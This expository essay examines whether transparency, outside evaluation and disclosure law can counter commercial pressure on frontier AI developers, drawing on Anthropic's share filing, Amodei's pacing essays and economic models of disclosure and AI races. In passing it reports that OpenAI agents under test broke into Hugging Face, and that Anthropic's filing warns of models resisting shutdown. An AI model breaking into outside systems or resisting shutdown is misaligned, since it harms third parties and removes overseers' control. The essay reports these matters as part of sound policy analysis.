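# Transparency and external scrutiny as checks on profit-driven AI development

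## Commercial pressure on AI developers and the proposed outside checks

Transparency and external scrutiny are two ways to make AI companies answerable to outsiders. Transparency means that a company discloses information to the public or to an authority, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. External scrutiny means that people the company does not employ examine its systems or conduct. Advocates propose both as remedies for commercial pressure, meaning the incentives created by revenue, investors and rivals to release systems faster and spend less on safety. The companies concerned are frontier developers, the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

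### How a sensible company comes to spend too little on safety

Safety work takes time and money. Testers need weeks with a finished model, and safeguards block some requests from paying customers. The developer bears all of that burden, but if it skimps and a criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Economists call harm that a firm's decision causes to people outside the firm an externality.

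For example, suppose another month of testing would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales but prevent $300 million in expected damage, $40 million of which the developer would have borne through lawsuits and lost customers. The extra month would bring society a net gain of $200 million but leave the developer $60 million worse off, so a developer that counts only its own money would release the model now.

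Customers might correct this by paying more for the careful product, but they mostly can't tell which product that is. A hospital that buys access to a model can't know whether the developer spent two days or two months looking for ways to misuse it. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows things about its product that buyers, regulators and the public do not. The firm's own knowledge is also incomplete. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, in The New Republic, reports that Anthropic concedes in its share prospectus that it may discover some of a model's capabilities only after release. Disclosure rules can't inform outsiders about capabilities the developer hasn't found yet.

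Competition makes the problem worse. Even a manager who cares about the hospital and would gladly lose the $60 million must consider what happens when a competitor releases first. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals under looser limits. It adds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has held the market lead for long.

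### The sums involved

Anthropic provides the best view of AI developers' finances because it had to disclose its accounts to sell shares. It filed its registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, by the GlobalData analyst Grandhi (2026), gives revenue of $41 million for 2023 and about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. For the third quarter, thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion.

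Other widely quoted numbers have weaker sourcing. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for the run rate (current sales projected over a full year) at the end of July. That claim looks sound, since the third-quarter figure works out at about $67 billion a year. Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* repeats a forecast from the New York Times of more than $100 billion by the end of 2026. That forecast also comes from unnamed people and has no similar support yet.

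Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May, valuing it at $965 billion. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that estimates of the company's value in its share sale ranged from about $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The sale was expected to raise around $100 billion, more than the $86 billion SpaceX raised in June. OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish comparable accounts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the need to focus on safety. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also wants to see how the market receives other companies first.

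For the pull towards early release, one figure in Grandhi's analysis tells more than any valuation. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. On the Bloomberg total that is more than $13 billion in three months from products that did not exist half a year earlier. A delayed model would not forfeit all of that, since customers would go on using the old one for a while, but many of them have no long-term contract and can leave when a rival's model improves. Meanwhile the bills arrive on schedule. Grandhi counts nearly $266 billion in fixed or minimum commitments for computing power, plus about $321 billion in signed leases that have yet to begin. (Press counts differ with what they include.)

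Turning away customers also costs money. In August, Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its usage policies. It estimates that they supplied 5 to 7% of its revenue between January and September, or roughly $2 billion based on the figures above.

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and thezvi considers it profitable for the purposes that matter. It could pay for a good deal more testing, but waiting would risk falling behind its competitors, and its cash does not protect it from that.

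The filing also illustrates the externality. Securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong for them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the public gets little by comparison and calls for a second prospectus for everyone else. This criticism is slightly harsh, because Anthropic also warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that resist shutdown, as CBS News notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic wrote these warnings for prospective shareholders, and people who were never going to invest can't respond by withholding their money.

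### What the companies concede and what they answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes the fullest concession in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's dangers more acute. He had made a similar point in a January essay, calling the money at stake a "trap", which Quartz read partly as positioning. The September essay goes further by calling for slower progress. Amodei gives two reasons: AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and in July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

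Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its staff and systems. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, and he considers the evaluators essential to the other steps because nobody can trust a promise to go slowly without a way to check it.

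Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) uses hiring to explain how this works. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

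This argument has some merit. Safe products are often better products, and a developer whose model leaks a client's files will lose the client. But that incentive covers harm to customers, while externalities fall on other people. The hiring mechanism is also limited, because candidates can reward only practices they have heard of, and the evidence for it is Amodei's own word. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, finds the company's record on costly choices mixed and raises a stronger objection to the strategy. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also admits in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, and if so, it is a poor justification for being in front.

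In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts the diagnosis but argues that nobody should let the AI industry police itself, least of all on the advice of the man who is winning the race. In his newsletter the same week, Karpf observed that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay the share sale.

Anthropic has since delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The delay is a real sacrifice, and some evidence against the view that a company under this much pressure will never slow down by itself. But according to the same report, Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, while Anthropic, acting alone, plans to try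 waiting 14. The gap is about what one would expect from a company that would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

### Remedies inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to solve the problem in their founding documents. OpenAI began under the control of a nonprofit board and has a board safety committee that can hold back a release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's Form S-1, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The filing also says that the seven co-founders together hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

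The argument for such arrangements is that they keep investors from interfering with decisions to slow or stop development. Grandhi expects public shareholders to have limited influence over decisions that put safety ahead of returns. An internal body can also see everything within the company and stop a release the same day, which no outsider can do.

Critics doubt that a company's governance structure would restrain it under commercial pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Within days nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, and he was back in his post in under a week. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the staff and the computing power could go elsewhere. thezvi calculates that Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust, which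 he sees as a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The duty to "balance" sets no minimum for safety spending, and Delaware allows only stockholders with a sufficient holding to sue over it, which leaves out the people an accident would harm. Anthropic itself tells investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its purpose. Voluntary promises last only as long as the leadership wants to keep them, and early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development in some circumstances.

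Keeping investors out frees the founders from shareholders who want faster releases, but also from those who want more caution. Everything then depends on the founders' judgement, and people outside the company can't see how they exercise it.

### From information to changed conduct

Proposals for outside checks all rely on the same four steps. Somebody produces information about a model or a company's conduct. The information reaches a person or body able to act on it. That person or body penalizes or rewards the company. The company then changes its behavior. Amodei's hiring story, if accurate, includes all four steps: a developer's good practice becomes known, a candidate hears of it, the candidate turns down a rival, and the rival adopts the practice.

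There are five main routes along which this can happen.

| Route | Who learns | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Researchers, officials, rival developers | Find errors in the tests, copy good methods, criticise |
| Public and market response | Customers, investors, job candidates, reporters | Take their money, labour or goodwill elsewhere |
| Outside evaluation | Testers and auditors with non-public access | Confirm or contradict the company's claims |
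| Employee reports | Regulators, legislators, journalists | Investigate, hold hearings, publish |
| Law | Regulators and courts | Require disclosure, fine, award damages, block a release |

The routes depend on one another, and a failure at any step means that the whole process achieves nothing. As a precedent for embedded evaluators, Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. An evaluator without such backing may produce excellent information but deliver it to people who can't act on it. The last step can also fail, when a company responds to criticism with safety-washing, publishing or commissioning safety work that improves its image without changing its conduct.

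### Three positions

Many people who want more oversight would start with transparency. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* calls it the only viable check on AI companies in the absence of binding regulation. Disclosure can help outside experts catch mistakes in a developer's tests and give biosecurity officials time to prepare for a dangerous capability. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complains there that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". He also describes disclosure as a light demand because companies would still decide how to build their models.

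Because transparency rules are light, they attract people with quite different worries. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, by a former government official who fears over-regulation by the American states, proposes a federal law requiring developers that spend above a threshold on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. Courts would deal with actual harm under existing common law, and states could not pass several kinds of AI law for three years. It argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for the technology itself. Amodei similarly asked for a national transparency standard in 2025. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he thought legislation might become necessary because companies' incentive to disclose could change as their models grew more powerful.

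A second camp considers transparency too weak without binding limits. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna responded to the September essay by demanding civil and criminal liability and a ban on AI that improves itself. His colleague Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei has moved some way towards this camp. His November proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block a model's training or use, and he argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The two camps disagree mostly about the third link of the chain, which is whether lost customers and bad press can outweigh billions of dollars in early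 sales. Disclosure may be enough if they can, but otherwise somebody needs the power to impose fines or bans.

The third position is that such duties slow useful work and protect the companies already on top. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only wealthy, established firms could afford to comply, so Anthropic would gain from the rules its chief executive recommends. The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument half a century ago, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recalls his claim that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation. The objection is strongest against licences and limits on training. It is weaker against a reporting duty with a spending threshold like Hyperdimensional's, which would spare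 a small newcomer, although the threshold could be lowered over time and reports take skilled people away from other work. Karpf and Khanna also distrust rules that the industry writes for itself, but they conclude that legislators should write stricter ones, while The American Conservative is wary of the whole project of regulation.

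## How outside information can change a profit-seeking firm's decisions

A developer deciding whether to skip a safeguard, such as a final round of misuse testing, faces something like a bet. Let B be the money it gains by skipping. Let d be the chance that the omission becomes known to someone able to act on it, and S the loss that this person or body then imposes, whether through lost sales, fines, damages or departing staff. A developer that cares only about money skips the safeguard when

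B > d × S

Say B is $200 million and S is $1 billion. If the chance of exposure, d, is 0.1, the developer expects to lose $100 million, so skipping the safeguard is more profitable. If d is 0.3, it expects to lose $300 million and does better to keep the safeguard. The decision changes at d = 0.2. Outside scrutiny can therefore change this developer's decision even if inspectors miss seven omissions in ten.

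Now cut S to $1 million, roughly the maximum fine in some American AI disclosure laws. Even if discovery is certain, the developer pays $1 million to gain $200 million. Better inspection can't help, because d is already as high as it can go. An enormous penalty is just as useless when d is zero, since nobody ever learns that there is something to punish. Visibility and sanctions multiply each other, so a reform that supplies only one of them may achieve nothing. (A small fine needn't mean a small S, though, because customers and staff may also leave.)

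### When the penalty is smaller than the harm

The inequality contains no term for the harm to outsiders, so that harm affects the decision only to the extent that somebody turns it into a loss for the developer. In the earlier example of the extra month of testing, outsiders would have to add just over $60 million in expected losses, much less than the full $300 million harm, to change the developer's decision.

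But many safety decisions are about how much to do, and in those cases a partial penalty leads to only partial safety. Suppose each week of testing costs $50 million, and four successive weeks would prevent expected harm of $200 million, $120 million, $70 million and $30 million. Society gains from the first three weeks. A developer that expects to pay for half the harm would save $100 million, $60 million and $35 million from those weeks, so it stops after two. If it expects to pay for a tenth, it doesn't test at all.

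To make the developer stop in the right place, the probability of discovery (d) times the developer's loss if discovered (S) has to equal the harm. When discovery is uncertain, S must therefore be larger than the harm. For example, if d is 0.3 and the expected harm is $300 million, S must be $1 billion. No S is large enough for very large accidents, because a company can't lose more than it has. This is a reason to give somebody the power to stop a release beforehand.

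A loss also deters a firm less the later it comes. A developer that wants a 15% annual return treats a $1 billion loss five years away as about $500 million today. At d = 0.3, the expected loss falls to roughly $150 million, and skipping the safeguard is profitable again. AI developers earn most of their money from models only a few months old, while lawsuits can take years.

The developer can also lower d, the chance of exposure. Suppose it could spend $20 million on secrecy and cut d from 0.3 to 0.1. If S is $1 billion, skipping would then have an expected cost of $120 million, including the spending on secrecy, against a gain of $200 million. Raising S deters skipping up to a point, but it also makes secrecy more valuable. Each 0.1 reduction in d saves the developer an expected $100 million when S is $1 billion and $300 million when S is $3 billion. Heavier penalties therefore need to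 come with sources of information that the company can't easily shut off.

Real managers don't know d or S, so they act on guesses. Some also care about more than money, which lowers the value they place on B. Neither point weakens the basic result much, but the first matters a lot in practice because a penalty that managers don't expect can't deter them.

### The argument that silence gives a firm away

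So far, the information has had to come from outside the developer's control. Two economists working at the same time found conditions under which the firm would disclose it voluntarily.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, he does best to state the exact number.

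The same reasoning applies to a group of firms. Suppose five developers sell products that buyers would value at $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million if they knew how safe each one was. Buyers know these five values but not which developer's product has which value. They pay a silent developer the average value of the products from all developers still silent.

| Round | Developers still silent ($ million) | Price of a silent developer's product | Who gains by speaking |
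|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | $30 million | 40 and 50 |
| 2 | 10, 20, 30 | $20 million | 30 |
| 3 | 10, 20 | $15 million | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | $10 million | Nobody |

In a process economists call unravelling, each time the better developers disclose information, the average quality of those still silent falls, which gives the next-best a reason to disclose too. Eventually only the worst developer has nothing to gain from disclosing, and outsiders can identify it by its silence.

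Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker, as a salesman does with a customer or a regulated firm with its regulator. The decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the interested party's best response is to disclose everything. The result doesn't require competition, since Grossman proved it for a monopolist who dealt with each customer only once and so had the most to gain from misleading them.

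If this were true of AI developers, the case for mandatory disclosure would be weak. A law against lying would be enough, because the market would penalize developers that withheld information.

### Why firms can stay silent anyway

The result depends on several assumptions, and later economists showed what happens when those assumptions fail. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, cover the main cases.

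One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose instead that each of the five developers must spend $12 million to produce evidence and have it verified. The $50 million developer still discloses, and once it has, so does the $40 million one. The $30 million developer would then net $18 million by disclosing but can get $20 million by staying silent, so unravelling stops with three of the five silent. When quality is spread evenly over a range, a firm stays silent if its quality exceeds the bottom of the range by no more than twice the disclosure cost. Smith's notes include costs that arise because competitors can use the information, and report that companies often redact the contracts they have to file with the American securities regulator. AI developers have a further reason to withhold information, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a weapon could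 help a criminal do the same.

Buyers may also be unsure whether the firm has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts whose release wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. One answer, as Smith explains it, is that a manager with bad news can pass to the market as a manager with no news, because uninformed managers have no credible way to prove their ignorance.

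Suppose each of the five developers has a 50% chance of never having run the relevant test. Buyers value an untested product at the overall average of $30 million. Developers that tested and got either of the two worst results stay silent, and buyers pay about $26 million for a silent developer's product, so the worst developer collects about $26 million for a product worth $10 million. If the chance that a developer never tested falls to 10%, only the one with the worst result stays silent, and the price of its product drops to about $17 million. A rule that makes every developer run a test can therefore lead developers to publish their results even if it doesn't require publication, because silent developers can no longer claim that they never tested.

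An AI developer that reports no dangerous capability may have searched thoroughly and found none, or may not have looked hard. It has some reason not to look if bad results would hurt it and outsiders would believe that it didn't know.

Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't revealed. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed, to distinguish senders who misjudged receivers from senders who exploited them.

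In a laboratory experiment, senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, and buyers of AI models get little feedback because serious failures are rare and the developer may have replaced the product by the time one occurs. Professional buyers, such as a hospital's purchasing department, may be harder to fool than laboratory participants, but those who have never seen a bad outcome have also had little chance to learn.

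Milgrom analyzed a version of his game in which a seller has many pieces of data and even a suspicious buyer can absorb only a few of them. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller reports the most favorable few. A sophisticated buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown, and so isn't fooled on average, but still never learns how bad the omitted results are. Someone writing a long safety report for busy readers can similarly put the most favorable results in the summary.

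For externalities, the most damaging problem is that unravelling depends on buyers paying more for the quality in question. A company that buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that protect strangers from a biological weapon. If safety for outsiders doesn't raise the price, the developer earns no more by disclosing it than by staying silent. Grossman's second mechanism has the same limit. He argues that when quality is too expensive to describe or verify, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could promise to compensate customers whose files its model leaks. But if a criminal customer uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital has no warranty because it wasn't a party to the sale.

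Some AI safety information meets the conditions. A developer always knows whether it ran a test, how many days the test took and whether outsiders took part. It can state these facts in a sentence without helping a rival or a criminal, and an auditor with access to its records can check them. Readers can therefore reasonably assume the worst when a developer leaves them out. The conditions also hold fairly well for risks to customers, such as leaked data. They hold least well for dangerous capabilities whose victims are outside the market, where a claim like "our safeguards are adequate" is about as hard to verify as the claim by Grossman's doctor that he is the best in the world.

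According to Smith, however, companies disclose bad news more often than these theories can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Both motives could apply to AI developers, and the fear of lawsuits is stronger where the law makes concealment expensive.

### What has to happen after publication

Publishing information is only the first step in changing a firm's decisions. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen American and international policies that require organizations to publish facts about their products or conduct, from corporate accounts to nutrition labels and school report cards. It describes an "action cycle" that such a policy must complete. People have to notice the new information, understand it and use it when making a choice. The organization then has to notice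 that they used it, and respond.

Several things must happen before a safety report can change an AI developer's decisions by affecting its sales. If a hospital is choosing between two AI models, its purchasing staff must see the report before they sign a contract. They must be able to compare it with the other developer's report, which is difficult if the two developers ran different tests. They must also care enough about safety for it to outweigh a difference in price or convenience. Even if the hospital picks the safer model, the losing developer still has to find out why. If its sales team attributes the loss to price, the developer will cut the price and leave its safeguards unchanged.

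In the inequality, noticing and understanding help to determine d, while people's choices determine S. Whether managers learn the values of d and S depends on the organization's own attention. If each of four independent steps has a 60% chance of success, the whole cycle succeeds about 13% of the time. That would be too low to deter the developer in the $200 million example, where d had to reach 0.2. At 70% for each step, the figure is 24%, which would be just enough. Modest improvements at several steps can therefore raise the overall chance of success more than perfecting one step.

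Fung and colleagues conclude that transparency policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, and that the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for. They argue that successful policies must provide accurate information, keep ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes and, above all, serve the needs of ordinary citizens.

### The objection that nobody reads it

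Other scholars think better design would not solve the problem. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." His examples are the fine print that people deride and the long terms they click through. In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) attribute the failure of disclosure laws to the politics that produce them, the incentives of the companies that must comply, and readers' limited ability to use the information. They add that these laws often harm the people they are supposed to help.

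That could happen with AI. If nobody reads a safety report, publishing it does not change d. It may even reduce S, because a company that disclosed a danger deep in a long document can later say that it warned everyone. Legislators can also claim to have dealt with the problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want policymakers to decide which problems need meaningful regulation and then ask what kind would help.

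Supporters of disclosure usually argue that the public doesn't have to read reports if specialists read them on its behalf. *Sunlight Solution*, The American Prospect's review of the book by Fung and colleagues, describes disclosure laws as serving both consumers who want to make better choices and the citizen groups and journalists who can find and publicize an organization's failures. A few competent readers may be enough. If twenty specialists, working independently, each have a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in a report, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 88%.

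This reply is a good one for AI, and better than it would be for mortgage terms or website conditions. The borrower who doesn't understand a mortgage is the person who signs it, and an expert's general warning may not reach the borrower in time. With a frontier model, the people most at risk often have no decision to make. A patient's own choice of model can't protect a hospital from somebody else's misuse. An official, insurer or large customer who understands the report might be able to act for that patient. Fung and colleagues' insistence on writing for ordinary citizens therefore seems misplaced for the technical parts of a safety report. Making those parts clear to everyone might remove details that an expert needs.

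The 88% is too high, however, because twenty specialists who read the same document are no more likely than one to find a test result that the developer left out. Specialists also need results they can compare between companies. *Full Disclosure* describes a newer form of transparency that would publish facts in standardized, comparable formats and let people use information technology to sort them and add their own. But its chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency* warns that technology won't free such policies from political and economic pressures. A developer that dislikes a comparison can still lobby against the common format it depends on.

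Specialists also rarely control S. A flaw that a researcher finds raises d only if someone who can fine the developer or cancel a large contract learns of it and is willing to believe the researcher over the company.

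## How openness between competing developers affects the race

Transparency could add to the commercial pressure it is supposed to relieve, because competing developers also read what a company publishes and, unlike outside researchers, can act on it at once. A developer that learns a rival is about to overtake it may skip its last weeks of testing.

### A race in which knowing more is dangerous

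*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a short mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

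Each team values winning safely at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a weaker team usually can't catch up by dropping its precautions.

The model's predictions come from the Nash equilibrium, in which each team's choice is its best response to the others' choices. For n teams, the predictions depend on what the teams know. Here x is the winner's capability and Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams.

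| Each team knows the capability of | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, itself included | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Itself only | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ up to en − e + 1 |
| Everybody | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ), without the last term if µ < e |

In the last case, if the leader wins with safety level s, the runner-up gets (1 − e)s. The runner-up would therefore cut its own safety as far as (1 − e)s to win, but no further. To stay in front, the leader needs a capability lead, Δ, of at least e × s, the difference between the two safety levels. The highest safety level it can choose and still stay in front is therefore Δ / e.

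Suppose two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 2, and A's capability is 1.5 while B's is 1.2. A wins in all three of the following cases, but the chance of disaster rises as the teams learn more. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that number, so A's is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If both know both capabilities, A cuts its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

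Knowledge would have helped if B's capability had been 0.3. A would have seen a lead of 1.2 and kept full precautions, where private knowledge alone would have left a 25% risk. The overall effect depends on how often the teams turn out to be close, and the formulas average over every possible draw:

| Setting | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|
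| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. The risk therefore falls much faster as µ grows with private knowledge than with public knowledge. But in the second row, where enmity and µ are both lower, public knowledge is safer. The third row suggests that the number of rivals can matter far more than what they know.

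Total ignorance is always safest in this model. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now have working AI systems and test scores, so they can't be totally ignorant. The useful comparison is therefore between private and public knowledge, and neither is always safer in the model.

The danger also depends on there being a single prize that always goes to the team with the best score. Nobody in the model fines a careless team or refuses to buy from it, and the teams can't make agreements. Most importantly, the teams learn about one another's capability but publish nothing about their precautions.

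### When the leader might still lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model two states race for a dangerous technology, and the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level. They call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of luck, and as m grows without limit the model turns into the earlier one. Suppose two equally capable developers both take full precautions, and then one abandons them all. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% if m is 1, and to more than 99% if m is 6.

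At the simulated parameter values, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, close rivals gain too little from cutting corners, and a weak competitor that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. The original result therefore holds only in highly decisive races.

It is hard to tell how decisive the AI race is (the value of m). No leading developer has held the market lead for long, which suggests that m is low. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and people know how effort turns into results, as is true of much recent AI development. Automated AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one. A developer that wrongly thinks a small lead will decide the race will still cut corners, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against unfounded hype about rapid progress.

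The historical evidence from Emery-Xu and colleagues is suggestive at best. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, a close second, hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal but kept the real numbers secret. American planners thought they were far behind, so they built quickly. By 1961 they had learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. Yet the American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the growth came after the planners knew the real numbers. The missile race also involved a false estimate, while the states in the model know the true range of possible capabilities.

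In other models, whether a wide, visible gap calms a race depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones. Publishing how far apart the rivals are could then be harmless among companies that only want each other's customers, but dangerous between hostile governments.

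The loser of an AI race can also cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any developer had won the race. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the danger rises when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care. They also find that a state that greatly fears a disaster takes fewer precautions when its rival is reckless than when its rival shares its fear. A careful developer might therefore take more precautions if it knew that its rivals were careful too.

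### Knowing that a rival is careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, work out when this would happen. All three were at OpenAI when they wrote it. They treat each company as choosing between cooperating, which means keeping up an acceptable investment in safety, and defecting. Let p be the chance a developer gives to its rival being careful. The developer does better to be careful if

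p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A developer earns *a* if both developers are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it is careless, and *d* if both are careless.

Suppose the outcome is worth $100 million to a developer if both it and its rival are careful, $20 million if only the developer is careful, $90 million if only the rival is, and $40 million if neither is. The developer will be careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful, p, is above two thirds. If it puts p at one half, it expects $60 million from care and $65 million from carelessness, so it cuts corners, although both companies would prefer to be careful together. If an inspector the developer trusts visits the rival and p rises to 0.8, it expects $84 million from care and $80 million from carelessness, so it will be careful without a fine or a new law.

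This works only because a developer earns less by exploiting a careful rival than by being careful too. If c were $110 million, the developer would cut corners even if it were certain that its rival was being careful. Game theorists call that situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the AI companies' position. In that case, knowing that its rival is careful would keep the developer careful only if something else, such as a penalty or the loss of customers, also lowered c.

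Repeated competition can give developers a reason to keep their safety promises. If a developer cheats to earn an extra $10 million this year and its rival becomes careless in response, the developer will earn $40 million instead of $100 million next year. This deters cheating only if the rival notices and the competition continues. Askell and colleagues point out that very fast progress would make the race more like a single round. A race with a finish line is therefore bad in both kinds of model, because it makes a rival's capability more alarming and its promises less reliable.

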